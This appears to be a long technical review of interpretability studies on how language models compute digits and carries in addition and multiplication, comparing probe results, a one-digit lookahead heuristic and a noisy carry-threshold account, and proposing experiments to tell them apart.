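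Yan's probes for exact sums seem to contradict the digit probes. Each exact-sum probe distinguishes ten consecutive results, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the units digit. It does this almost perfectly from about layer 19. Yet the probe for the units digit of arbitrary sums, at the same position in the same model, does not level off until about nine layers later.

Yan's explanation is that the model first computes the result and then, in deeper layers, represents its digits in more detail. That may be right, but differences between the probes could produce the same gap.

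One difference is that the general probe has only about 80 training examples for each units digit, compared with 320 for the exact-sum probes, because Yan trained it on 80% of 1,000 problems. Those 800 examples may be too few to find the right direction in a hidden state with 4,096 entries, unless the digit is a strong part of the signal. The late plateau could therefore mark the layer where the units digit becomes prominent enough for a small training set, not where it first appears. In the table above, the two kinds of probe with hundreds of examples per class level off at layer 19, and the one with about 80 levels off at layer 28.

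The narrow range also makes the task itself easier. Each units digit occurs only once from 500 to 509, so a precise representation of the result's size is enough to identify it. The ten results occupy neighbouring intervals on a line, which a linear classifier can separate. Over all three-digit results, the same representation would be almost useless for this task. Layer 19 might therefore contain the result as a quantity, and the separate digits might appear later. It might even contain only the two operands as quantities, since a linear probe can add them itself.

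This explanation requires the hidden states to represent size precisely enough for the probe to distinguish 503 from 504, a difference of about 0.2%. When Zhu and colleagues estimated the size of numbers from the hidden states of other models, fewer than half of their predictions came within 1%. A representation of size alone is therefore unlikely to explain near-perfect accuracy, though it could contribute together with a partial digit code.

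The training and test sums may also overlap, though this is a smaller concern. Ignoring order, only 251 pairs of non-negative whole numbers add up to 500. A set of 400 such sums must therefore contain repeats or mirrored pairs, such as 147 + 353 and 353 + 147, and one may be in the training set and the other in the test set. This probably explains little of the gap. Such overlap is less common for results from 900 to 909, which each have at least 451 pairs, yet the curve has the same shape there.

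Two further tests could separate these explanations. Training the general units probe on several thousand sums would show whether its plateau moves toward layer 19. Applying the probe for 500 to 509 to sums from 600 to 609 would show whether it has found a units digit that is independent of the rest of the number. Until someone runs these tests, I would conclude only that Llama's units digit is readable by layer 28, since the model may compute it earlier.

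### What happens in Mistral and Qwen?

Because Llama must compute the later digits early, Yan's main results cannot show whether a model would do so when it did not have to. Yan's repeat experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct and two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and AceMath-7B-Instruct, are more relevant to that question. Mistral and Qwen use single-digit tokens, so a clearly readable units digit in their hidden states at the equals sign would conflict with the bound of 0.24.

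Yan presents the digit probes for these models as curves, without stating their accuracies or how each model splits numbers into tokens. Yan claims that the same ordering of signals "largely persists" across models, with small shifts in depth. Taken strictly, this would mean that digits are readable in Mistral's late layers. But the claim summarizes several kinds of probe, and Yan also notes that Llama has the clearest and most consistent signals, which would be consistent with a weaker units-digit signal in the other models. The claim is too general to overturn a bound that Baeumel and colleagues measured specifically for s_0, using more than four times as many sums.

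For the single-digit models, the exact-sum experiment measures the accuracy of the models' answers, not of probes. Mistral gets 62% to 82% of these sums right, depending on the range, compared with 95% of ordinary three-digit sums. Llama's accuracy rounds to 100% in every range.

These ranges are unusually hard for a model that writes from left to right, because every result in them has a 0 in the tens place. If the units produce a carry, the operands' tens digits must therefore add up to 9, and the carry passes into the hundreds. This happens in about 45% of the sums in these ranges, compared with 4.5% for random operands. Yan's experiment contains many cascading carries, although Yan did not design it to test them.

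Sums of exactly 500 are the extreme case, because 90% of them contain a cascade. Their units digits add up to 10 and start one unless both operands end in 0. Yan notes an anomaly in the plots for the three other models, which answered only about 10% of these sums correctly. This matches the share of sums without a cascade, which suggests that cascades may cause these errors. However, cascades cannot fully explain the errors of every model. Qwen2.5-Math gets only 20% to 37% of the sums in these ranges right, whereas a model that failed on every cascade and made no other mistakes would get about 55%.

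## Does a one-digit lookahead explain the errors models make?

The one-digit lookahead heuristic (H1) correctly predicts which kind of sum models get wrong most often, but it overestimates how often they get those sums wrong. Baeumel and colleagues proposed it to explain their probe results, then tested it against the digits that models write.

### How H1 guesses a carry

Under H1, a model about to write s_i uses its own column sum t_i and the next column sum t_(i−1), and nothing further to the right. It therefore doesn't know the carry into that next column, only its range. The smallest possible carry is 0. The largest, with k operands, is c_max = floor(9k/10), which is 1 for two operands and 3 for four. This leaves two candidates for the carry into column i:

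- floor(t_(i−1) / 10), if the next column receives no carry
- floor((t_(i−1) + c_max) / 10), if it receives the largest possible carry

If the two candidates are equal, the carry is certain. If they differ, the model picks one of them with equal probability. It adds the carry to t_i and writes the last digit of the total.

For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the candidates for the carry into the hundreds are floor(9/10) = 0 and floor(10/10) = 1. The hundreds digits sum to 3, so the model writes 3 or 4 and is right half the time. For 147 + 293, both candidates are 1 and the model always writes the correct 4.

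In the four-operand sum 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the hundreds digits sum to 6 and the tens digits to 28. The candidate carries into the hundreds are floor(28/10) = 2 and floor(31/10) = 3, so the model writes 8 or 9. The correct digit is 9, because the units sum to 21 and their carry of 2 brings the tens to 30.

Under H1, a model adding two operands has to guess only when the next column sums to 9, but with four operands it has to guess whenever that sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. H1 therefore predicts that accuracy on the first digit falls as the number of operands grows.

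### Do the errors occur where H1 predicts them?

Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 three-digit sums, DS1 to DS5, to test H1 on two operands. Each set has a different pattern of carries. The table shows the percentage of sums on which each model wrote the correct first digit. The Gemma-7B scores come from the first version of the paper.

| Set | Example | H1 | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
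|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1: no carry, tens do not sum to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| DS2: only the units carry | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| DS3: the units' carry passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50 | 77 | 81 | 68 | 94 |
| DS4: the tens carry | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| DS5: no carry, but the tens sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50 | 71 | 86 | 75 | 80 |

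All four models are nearly perfect on DS1, DS2 and DS4, and clearly worse on DS3 and DS5, where the tens digits sum to 9. This pattern is the best evidence for H1. But the models score from 68% to 94% on DS3 and DS5, higher than the 40% to 60% that a model guessing at random would usually score on a set of 100 sums.

A different guessing rule would not make a one-digit lookahead fit these results. The tens digits sum to 9 in both DS3 and DS5, but the sets differ in their units digits. A model that ignored the units would therefore assume a carry equally often in both sets. If it assumed one 70% of the time, it would get 70% of DS3 and 30% of DS5 right. Whatever the rate, its two scores would add up to about 100%. The actual totals are 148% for Mistral-7B, 167% for Gemma-7B, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B. All four models therefore use some information from the units when they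 write the hundreds digit, unless the two sets differ in some other way that a model could exploit.

Baeumel and colleagues notice that Gemma 2 9B does better than expected on DS3, and suggest that the model tends to write the carry in uncertain cases. That would explain why it scores higher on DS3 than on DS5, but not why both scores are so high.

None of this conflicts with the low probe accuracy on s_0, because a hidden state can contain the units' carry without the units digit.

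When a model wrongly starts the answer to 246 + 155 with 3, it tends to continue to 391, not 301. Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as the model staying as close as possible to the correct answer, 401, but column addition also gives 391 if the model drops the carry from the units. Their other example, 256 + 142 = 398, fits their interpretation better. A model that wrongly starts with 4 tends to write 400, whereas adding a nonexistent carry from the units would give 408.

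In an appendix to the first version, Baeumel and colleagues also apply their probes to the five sets. They report that s_1 is relatively well represented on DS1, DS2 and DS4, but both s_1 and s_2 are poorly represented on DS3 and DS5. The result for s_2 adds little because the last hidden state determines which digit the model writes, so a probe for the correct digit should do badly when the model is about to write a wrong one.

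DS2 is more interesting because the carry from the units changes the tens digit. In 236 + 125 = 361, the tens digits sum to 5, but the answer has a 6. If the hidden state contained no information about the units, the best guess for s_1 would be 5. Good probe accuracy on DS2 would be another sign that the units' carry reaches the hidden state. But the description covers three sets together, so accuracy on DS2 may be lower than on the other two.

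### What accuracy should H1 give?

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that H1 gets the first digit of a two-operand sum right 97.4% of the time, from (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/19. This gives all 19 possible column sums equal weight, although some come from more digit pairs than others. With random digits, the expected accuracy is 95%. This correction follows from the definition of H1 and is not a published result. Their dataset allows only results below 1,000, which raises the share of sums whose tens digits add to 9 from 10% to 10.1% if all allowed pairs are equally likely.

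The same correction applies to more operands. Adding one random digit to a column makes every last digit of the column sum equally likely. With k operands, for k up to 10, H1 requires a guess for k − 1 of the ten possible last digits. Its expected accuracy is 1 − (k − 1)/20, or 85% for four operands, compared with a published 87.8%. The published prediction for eleven operands also contains a slip, since the formula gives 55% but the table of predictions lists 54.0%.

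The table below shows how often models write the correct first digit of a two-operand sum, with and without one solved example in the prompt. The Mistral-7B scores are from the later version of the paper and differ slightly from those in the earlier version.

| Model | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.1% | 98.0% |
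| Gemma 2 9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Baeumel and colleagues present H1 as an upper bound on accuracy, and treat these scores as close to that bound of 97.4%. But Gemma 2 9B exceeds it in both settings. The standard error on 5,000 sums is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference. With one example, every model except Gemma 2 2B exceeds the corrected figure of 95%.

Without an example, Gemma 2 9B gets the first digit wrong on only 1.2% of sums. Even if all of these errors fell on sums where the tens digits add to 9, the model would get 88% of those sums right. This figure agrees well with its scores of 94% on DS3 and 80% on DS5.

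Most of Mistral-7B's errors don't occur on the sums where H1 predicts them, although its accuracy of 94.0% is close to H1's prediction. Its scores on DS3 and DS5 imply that sums that have a 9 in the tens column and that it gets wrong make up about 2.6% of all sums. It gets 6.0% of all sums wrong, so more than half of its errors must be on other sums. At the error rate this implies for those sums, it should have made about eleven errors on the 300 sums in DS1, DS2 and DS4, but it made none. The carry sets must therefore be easier than ordinary sums for some reason unrelated to the carry into the hundreds, perhaps the particular digits they contain.

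### Sums of up to eleven operands

Baeumel and colleagues also tested the models on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit operands, with 5,000 sums for each number of operands. When a result passes 999, its first digit is the carry out of the hundreds, and H1 applies one column further left. The next table compares H1 with scores from the first version of the paper, all in percent. Each model's cells show its accuracy without an example, then with one.

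| Operands | H1, published | H1, random digits | Best guess from one column | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 95 | about 95 | 94.6, 97.5 | 97.1, 98.1 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 90 | about 97 | 87.8, 93.8 | 85.1, 96.5 |
| 4 | 87.8 | 85 | about 95 | 79.2, 81.4 | 83.4, 90.7 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 80 | about 95 | 72.3, 70.8 | 80.4, 83.9 |

Accuracy falls as operands are added, as H1 predicts. When the prompt contains no example, the scores for three and four operands are lower than H1 predicts. When the prompt contains one example, Gemma-7B exceeds the published "upper bound" at every number of operands in the table.

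Both models do much worse on the longest sums than H1 predicts. With eight operands and no example, Mistral-7B gets 44% of first digits right and Gemma-7B gets 16%, while H1 predicts about 65%. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models rarely saw such sums in training. They may be right, but then something other than a short lookahead can also make accuracy fall as the number of operands grows, so a general decline is weak evidence for H1.

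H1 also has a more basic problem. The "best guess" column shows that most of the decline it predicts comes from its coin flip rather than its short lookahead. Suppose four operands have tens digits summing to 29. The carry into the hundreds is 2 if the units carry nothing and 3 if they carry anything. Four random units digits carry at least 1 in 93% of cases, so a model that always guessed 3 would be right 93% of the time without using the units digits, whereas the coin flip in H1 is right half the time.

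A model that always made the more likely guess would get about 95% of first digits right with four operands, a figure also calculated from the definitions. (The table assumes a single column to the right of the one the model looks at, and a second changes the figures by about one percentage point at most.) So a model that looks only one column ahead can still have high first-digit accuracy when adding four or five numbers. Gemma-7B's 90.7% on four operands is too high for H1, but a model that looks one column ahead and makes the more likely guess could reach it. The evidence that models use a second column comes mainly from DS3 and DS5, where the two scores add up to far more than 100%, and from Gemma 2 9B's high accuracy on two operands.

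### Does Llama look one digit ahead?

Llama-3-8B gets every sum in DS2 to DS5 right. Its answers there are single tokens, so these sums do not test whether it can anticipate a carry from a later token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit operands, whose sums take two tokens. The relevant digit is s_3, the last one in the first token. They compared three sets of 100 sums:

- DS6 has no carries, as in 111,234 + 111,514 = 222,748.
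- DS7 has a carry directly from the hundreds, as in 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156.
- DS8 has a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016.

H1 predicts that s_3 is easy on DS6 and DS7 and hard on DS8. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on s_3 does drop sharply on DS8. Llama-3-70B gets s_3 right on 79% of DS6, 67% of DS7 and 48% of DS8.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that H1 applies regardless of model size. The drop on DS8 is good evidence that cascading carries cause errors at 70 billion parameters too, but it is weaker evidence for H1 in particular. Llama-3-70B gets s_3 wrong on 21% of sums without any carry, and it gets the first digit of those sums wrong 30% of the time, so carries are not its only problem. A bigger weakness is the lack of a six-digit counterpart to DS5, in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 but nothing carries. Without one, nobody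 can check whether the scores on the two kinds of sum add up to more than 100%, as they do for the single-digit models.

Causal evidence from another group suggests that a carry can have an effect even when it comes from beyond the next column. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a few attention heads (parallel units that bring information from earlier positions) in a transformer's middle layers control the carry, and that different heads handle carries of different lengths. The heads for longer carries would have no role in a strict one-digit lookahead. However, Wang and colleagues also found that the model struggles with long sums, which they attribute to these heads not attending to the whole sequence.

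### A carry as a noisy quantity

Wen and colleagues propose an account without a fixed cutoff. On their view, a model doesn't choose between two possible carries on the basis of one column. It estimates the carry potential Φ, which gives the true carry when rounded down:

Φ_i = t_(i−1)/10 + t_(i−2)/100 + t_(i−3)/1000 + …

The model's estimate is Φ_i + ε, where ε is random noise with a normal distribution, mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model rounds its estimate down to get a carry, so it makes an error when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, then:

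P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here, Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the risk of missing a carry, and the second is the risk of adding an extra one. For small σ, the error rate is about 50% when Φ is a whole number and close to zero when Φ is halfway between two whole numbers. Wen and colleagues call this repeating curve a bathtub.

The second column has no influence under H1, but in the noisy account its influence depends on σ. With three operands, the second column adds at most 0.27 to the potential and the third at most 0.027. If σ is 0.05, a model benefits from the second column but hardly from the third.

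To test their account, Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that no recorded hidden state came after an earlier mistake. They then trained logistic regression probes, mostly on the final layer at the fifth digit of the answer, with balanced data for each target:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
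| The digit the model writes | 98.8% |
| The last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| The incoming carry | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
| The carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model is about to make an error | 82.4% |

These accuracies do not show that the carry is a continuous quantity inside the model. The probe for the potential, a regression whose output is rounded down, recovers the carry less accurately than the probe trained on the carry itself. The arrangement of the hidden states is better evidence for a continuous carry. Among states with the same column sum, those with different carries form separate clusters, and the states between the clusters are ordered by potential. A state with a potential of 0.9 lies closer to the states that have received a carry than one with a potential of 0.1. This ordering also appears in distances between the original 2,560-number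 vectors, so it is not just an artifact of the two-dimensional plots. The wrong answers come mostly from states in the gaps between clusters.

Wen and colleagues also pushed final-layer states from one cluster toward the next and recorded when the output digit changed. In their four examples, two states that had led to errors, with potentials of 1.96 and 2.00, switched digits after pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3. Two correct states, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, needed about 0.5. This fits the noisy account but is not a strict test of it, because a final-layer state that only narrowly favours one digit will switch after a small push, whatever made the margin narrow.

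### How well does the noisy account fit?

Error rates peak near whole-number potentials. Wen and colleagues fitted σ = 0.05, and their curve explains 80% of the variance in the error rate across intervals of Φ. The fit was somewhat worse for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers (σ about 0.05) and for Gemma-3-4B-IT on ten-digit numbers (σ about 0.07). The first and last digits of the answer do not follow the pattern.

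At the fifth digit, 657 of the 705 wrong digits (93%) are off by exactly 1. This supports the idea that most mistakes come from the carry, but H1 also predicts errors of 1. A correction method that rebuilds each digit from probes for the column sum and the carry got 96.0% of digits right when the true carry replaced the carry probe, but only 90.5% when the true column sum replaced the column-sum probe. The carry is therefore the weaker part of Qwen's calculation, however the model estimates it, so this result also fits both accounts.

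The curve describes where errors occur better than how many there are. If σ is 0.05 and potentials are spread evenly between whole numbers, the formula gives an average error rate of about 4% per digit. Qwen3-4B should then get roughly 65% of these ten- or eleven-digit answers entirely right, but it gets only 28%. Errors at the first and last digits may explain part of this gap, and mistakes in the column sums may explain a little more.

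The noisy account also doesn't predict how quickly accuracy falls as operands are added. Wen and colleagues fit σ separately for each number of operands, and get 0.05 for three, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. They suggest that more operands dilute the model's attention, which is plausible, but the noisy account would have fitted a slower or faster decline equally well. H1 has no adjustable parameter, so it makes a definite prediction for each number of operands, and we can tell that those predictions are inaccurate.

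The pattern may also be specific to addition. In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day fitted the same curve to Qwen3.5-2B's errors in multiplying two-digit numbers, and it did worse than a flat line.

### Separating the two accounts

Average accuracy on two-operand sums cannot distinguish H1 from a noisy threshold, because H1 predicts 95% for the first digit and a noisy threshold with σ = 0.05 predicts about 96%. The predictions differ much more for individual sums. For the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, the carry potential is the sum of the numbers formed by the operands' last two digits, divided by 100. The next table uses σ = 0.05 as an illustration, although that value was fitted to sums of three long numbers in a different model.

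| Sum | Tens digits sum to | Potential | Error rate under H1 | Error rate with a noisy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 = 390 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 147 + 252 = 399 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 150 + 250 = 400 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 161 + 241 = 402 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% |
| 159 + 249 = 408 | 9 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |

Under H1, 140 + 250 and 147 + 252 are equally hard, because the tens digits sum to 9 in both. With a noisy threshold, 147 + 252 is much harder, because its potential is only 0.01 below a carry. 150 + 250 is easy under H1, because the tens digits sum to 10 and guarantee a carry, but hard with a noisy threshold, because its potential lies exactly on the threshold.

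The noisy account can also be applied to DS1 to DS5. If the digits in each set are otherwise random, σ = 0.05 gives 69% on DS3, 76% on DS5 and at least 97% on each of the others. Gemma 2 2B scores 68% on DS3 and 75% on DS5. The close match is partly luck, since σ comes from another model and task. Still, a noisy threshold can produce scores well above 50% on these two sets and almost no errors on the other three. A smaller σ would give higher scores on both, like Gemma-7B's. The noisy account would also need a bias toward carrying to explain Gemma 2 9B, which does better on DS3 than on DS5.

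The five sets contain too few informative sums to settle the matter. The sums in DS4 that resemble 161 + 241 are those whose tens digits add to exactly 10. With random digits, these sums make up about a fifth of the set, so the noisy account predicts only about three errors in all of DS4, while H1 predicts none. The models made either none or one. That slightly favours H1 on this set, but the noisy account would also fit with a somewhat smaller σ.

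Yan's sums of exactly 500 also hint that H1 is right to focus on columns. The potential for the hundreds digit of such a sum is exactly 1.00 unless both operands end in 00, so a noisy threshold should give the right digit about half the time. But three of Yan's four models got only about 10% right, which matches the share of these sums without a cascade. This result fits a model that uses only the tens column and predicts no carry when the tens digits sum to 9, but not H1's coin flip, which would give about 55%. A noisy threshold slightly above 1 could also produce a low score.

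*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) may already provide more data for longer sums. It tested several models, including the 2025 systems Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. The analysis compared the first wrong digit in each answer with the total of the column to its right, including any carry into that column. Two combinations were much more common than any others: the digit was 1 too high and the next column totalled 9, or it was 1 too low and the next column totalled 10. These errors, which the paper calls "close carry" errors, account for most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers.

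A column total of 9 corresponds to a potential from 0.90 up to 1.00, and a total of 10 to a potential from 1.00 up to 1.10. Close carry errors therefore fall within 0.1 of the threshold, as the noisy account predicts. But H1 also predicts errors at these totals, because digits that sum to 9 give a total of 9 without an incoming carry and 10 with one. Bie and colleagues also find that close carry errors occur largely independently of one another, which is consistent with both accounts.

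Splitting the same errors by the sum of the column's digits, excluding any incoming carry, would help distinguish H1 from a noisy threshold. A total of 10 can come from digits that sum to 10 with no incoming carry or to 9 with one, and a total of 9 can come from digits that sum to 9 with no incoming carry or to 8 with one. Under H1, all close carry errors should occur next to columns whose digits sum to 9. Under a noisy threshold with σ = 0.05, more than a quarter of them should occur next to columns whose digits sum to 8 or 10.

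The cleanest new experiment would compare pairs such as 147 + 255 and 161 + 241. These have the same hundreds digits, the same total (402) and the same potential (1.02). The only relevant difference is that the tens digits sum to 9 in the first and 10 in the second. If a model makes errors only on the first, it treats the columns separately. If it makes errors equally often on both, its carry depends on the size of the lower digits as a whole. A few hundred such pairs per model would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the table. The experiment should avoid round numbers like 150 + 250, because a model may have memorised their sums.

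## What do probes find in longer sums and in multiplication?

A model can start on a long sum before it reaches the equals sign. In 13 + 24 + 41, it could store the running total 37 at the second plus sign, then add only 41. In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for such totals in several open models, mainly Qwen-72B, which has 80 layers and writes its answers starting with the leading digit.

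Their sums have 2 to 14 operands of one to three digits, sampled so that all totals were about equally common. They recorded hidden states only at the plus signs and the equals sign, because a hidden state at an operand would also encode that operand. Their main probe is a small nonlinear network, which they compared with a softmax classifier.

It would be more surprising if a probe could read the running total at a plus sign than if it could read the units digit in Llama, whose output layer needs that digit to pick a token. The token after a plus sign is part of the next operand, and the running total does not help to predict it.

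### How long does a running total survive?

Chen and colleagues began with an easy test, in which the probe picks the total from ten possibilities. The table gives the probe's highest percentage accuracy across the layers of Qwen-72B.

| Position | Operands so far | First ten layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 2 | 92 | 100 |
| Third plus sign | 3 | 92 | 99 |
| Fourth plus sign | 4 | 92 | 74 |
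| Fifth plus sign | 5 | 87 | 62 |
| Equals sign | 6 | 75 | 37 |

In the later layers, probes can read the total of two or three operands almost perfectly. With more operands, accuracy falls quickly to 37%, which is still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

In the harder test, a separate probe predicts each digit of a three-digit total, and the total counts as correct only if all three digits are right. Exact recovery is high at the second plus sign but drops sharply after the second addition. The scoring exaggerates this drop, because a modest loss of accuracy on each digit greatly lowers exact recovery. Chen and colleagues found that exact accuracy at the second addition equals the product of the accuracies for the three digits, so 90% accuracy on each digit gives 73%, and 60% on each gives 22%.

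The first ten layers seem to preserve long totals better than the later ones, but this difference is hard to interpret. With a prompt to ignore the formula and answer "apple", probe accuracy on Qwen did not change in the early layers but fell significantly in the later ones, so the totals in the later layers depend on the task. The early layers may contain only the operands, which a nonlinear probe could add itself. Chen and colleagues argue that these layers do compute the formula's value, because accuracy at the second plus sign stayed about the same when the formula ended in a subtraction. But the minus sign comes after the second plus sign, so the hidden state there could not reflect it.

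The way Qwen encodes the total also changes with depth. The softmax classifier can decode the total up to about layer 50. Between layers 50 and 65, the classifier's accuracy drops to nearly zero, while the nonlinear network's accuracy rises sharply. A researcher with only a linear probe might have concluded that the total disappears in these layers.

At the second plus sign, probe accuracy first rises above chance for the units digit, then at a later layer for the tens, and later still for the hundreds. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen adds from right to left, as people do. Yan did not find this order in Llama. The units digit is also the easiest for a probe to compute from the operands, since it depends on only two digits and no carry.

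Two further experiments concern how the model reaches the final answer, and neither gives strong support to running totals:

- For sums of the form a + b + c + d, probes read c + d best at an early layer, b + c + d at a later one, and the full sum last. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model adds one operand at a time. However, a model that had stored running totals from the left would need a + b + c as its last intermediate step, not b + c + d.
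- They also stopped later tokens from attending to the first operand, so that information about it could reach them only through the first plus sign. Qwen still got some one-digit sums right, though far fewer than before. Since only one operand comes before that sign, this shows that an operand can travel through a plus sign, but it does not test whether a total can.

Sums also get longer when their operands have more digits. Dalton probes two-, four- and six-digit sums, with separate test sets for isolated carries, carries that run through every column, and patterns that look like a long carry chain but are not one. The carry probes at answer digits pool all positions in the answer, so they can show that a column's carry is readable somewhere during the answer, but not how early it becomes readable. Dalton leaves result-digit probes at those positions out of the main analysis because the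 text may already contain the digit they have to predict.

### What does a product digit need?

Multiplication uses the same columns as addition, but each column sum t_k is a sum of products. If a_i is the first operand's digit at the 10^i place and b_j is the second operand's digit at the 10^j place, then t_k = Σ a_i · b_j over all pairs with i + j = k. The column total T_k, the result digit s_k and the next carry follow from t_k as in addition.

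Papers on multiplication often write s_k = Σ a_i · b_j for the column sum (not a result digit) and ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1) for the column total, called T_k here. The term r_(k−1) is the incoming carry.

For 47 × 56 = 2632, the columns are:

| Column | Column sum t_k | Carry in | Total T_k | Result digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 4×6 + 7×5 = 59 | 4 | 63 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 4×5 = 20 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
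| Thousands | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. The largest in 9999 × 9999 is 35. Looking one column ahead also helps less. In a product of two-digit numbers, the carry into the tens can be as large as 8, so the sum of the tens column before that carry is added determines the carry into the hundreds only if the sum ends in 0 or 1. In 47 × 56, this sum is 59, so the carry into the hundreds could be 5 or 6.

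For a model that writes the leading digit first, looking ahead is harder in multiplication than in addition. A model that writes the units first does not need to look ahead, because every carry comes from a column it has already passed. It still has to add up many products, and it cannot work out the carry from the written digits alone, since column totals of 23 and 63 both leave a 3 but carry 2 and 6.

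Adding the products can be the difficult part even when a model writes them out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes very small models that learned to split 983 × 43 into six products. In one printed example, the model lists the right products (36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9) but gives their sum as 43992 instead of 42269, so only the leading digit is correct. These models scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, mainly because they had to add up to nine terms in one step.

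### Why are the first and last digits easier?

The last digit of a product should be the easiest to write because it depends only on the last digits of the operands, while the first digit can depend on every digit of the operands. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, give an extreme example: the square of 31622776601683793319 starts with 9, and the square of the next whole number starts with 1.

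The experiment used two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, all of which write the leading digit first. Each prompt contained two solved multiplications. Confidence was the probability of the correct digit, averaged over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The table shows these averages for products of two five-digit numbers.

| Model | First digit | Last digit, after the model's own digits | Last digit, after the correct digits |
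|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The models' confidence was higher on the digit that should be hard than on the one that should be easy. Each figure averages only ten problems, and Mistral's 0.55 has a standard deviation of 0.35, so that average is uncertain by about 0.1.

Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models get the first digit by rounding. For 592 × 392 = 232,064, a model could multiply 600 by 400 and write the 2 of 240,000. Rounding this way needs no carries, so a model's confidence in the first digit is poor evidence that it has worked out the columns to the right.

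The rise in the third column is harder to explain, since the last digit doesn't depend on the higher ones. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the model's internal state differs after correct and incorrect digits, and that a model may continue a wrong answer with more wrong digits. A simpler explanation is that some of the low confidence may come from the models failing to track how many digits the answer has, a problem that correct earlier digits would reduce. On 592 × 392, both Llama models most often predicted the end of the answer at the sixth place, not a wrong digit.

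Training specifically on multiplication corrects the last digit of the answer but not the middle digits. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers. They put spaces between the digits so that each became its own token, and kept the leading digit first. Accuracy exceeded 95% at both ends of the answer and dropped to about 10% in the middle. The pattern was the same with 6,480 training examples as with 64,800.

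Deng and colleagues explain this U-shape by the number of input digits that each result digit requires. They keep a few digits of the operands, replace the rest with zeros, multiply, and count how often the chosen result digit comes out right:

- For the units digit, keeping the two units digits always works.
- For the leading digit, keeping the two leading digits often works. In 47 × 56, 40 × 50 = 2000 gives the right 2. In 93 × 47 = 4371, 90 × 40 = 3600 gives 3 instead of 4.
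- For the middle digits, no small selection works well, because many products and carries contribute.

They argue that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and use more input digits only when necessary. They conclude that the models do not learn the multiplication algorithm. The U-shape alone does not prove this, because a model learning to carry would also learn the first and last digits more easily.

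Results for multiplication by a single digit are similar. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), models learn the first and last digits of five-digit by one-digit products fastest. The units digit needs no carry, and the leading digit is only a carry. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that models learn the digits from both ends at once, even when multiplying a 50-digit number by a single digit.

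### Can a probe find the column total?

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) disputes a common view that transformers fail at multiplication because each middle digit depends on too many distant inputs. The most detailed case for this view comes from a study that compared a model that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with one that did not.

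The researchers trained the successful model with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the partial products and their running sums between the question and the answer. With each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of this working, until only the operands and the answer remained, so the model had to do internally what it used to write out. For comparison, they trained the same network on examples without any working.

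| Training | Layers | Whole products right |
|---|---|---|
| Without working | 2 | about 1% |
| Without working | 12 | about 1% |
| Implicit chain of thought | 2 | 100% |
| Without working, but with T_k as an extra training target | 2 | 99% |

The models that failed still got about 80% of individual digits right.

All of these models write the units digit first, so none of them needs carry lookahead. The researchers reverse the operands as well. For 8331 × 5015, the model receives 1338 and 5105 and should answer 56997714, which is 41,779,965 backwards. When the model writes s_k, a linear regression probe predicts T_k, the total of the current column, rather than a later result digit.

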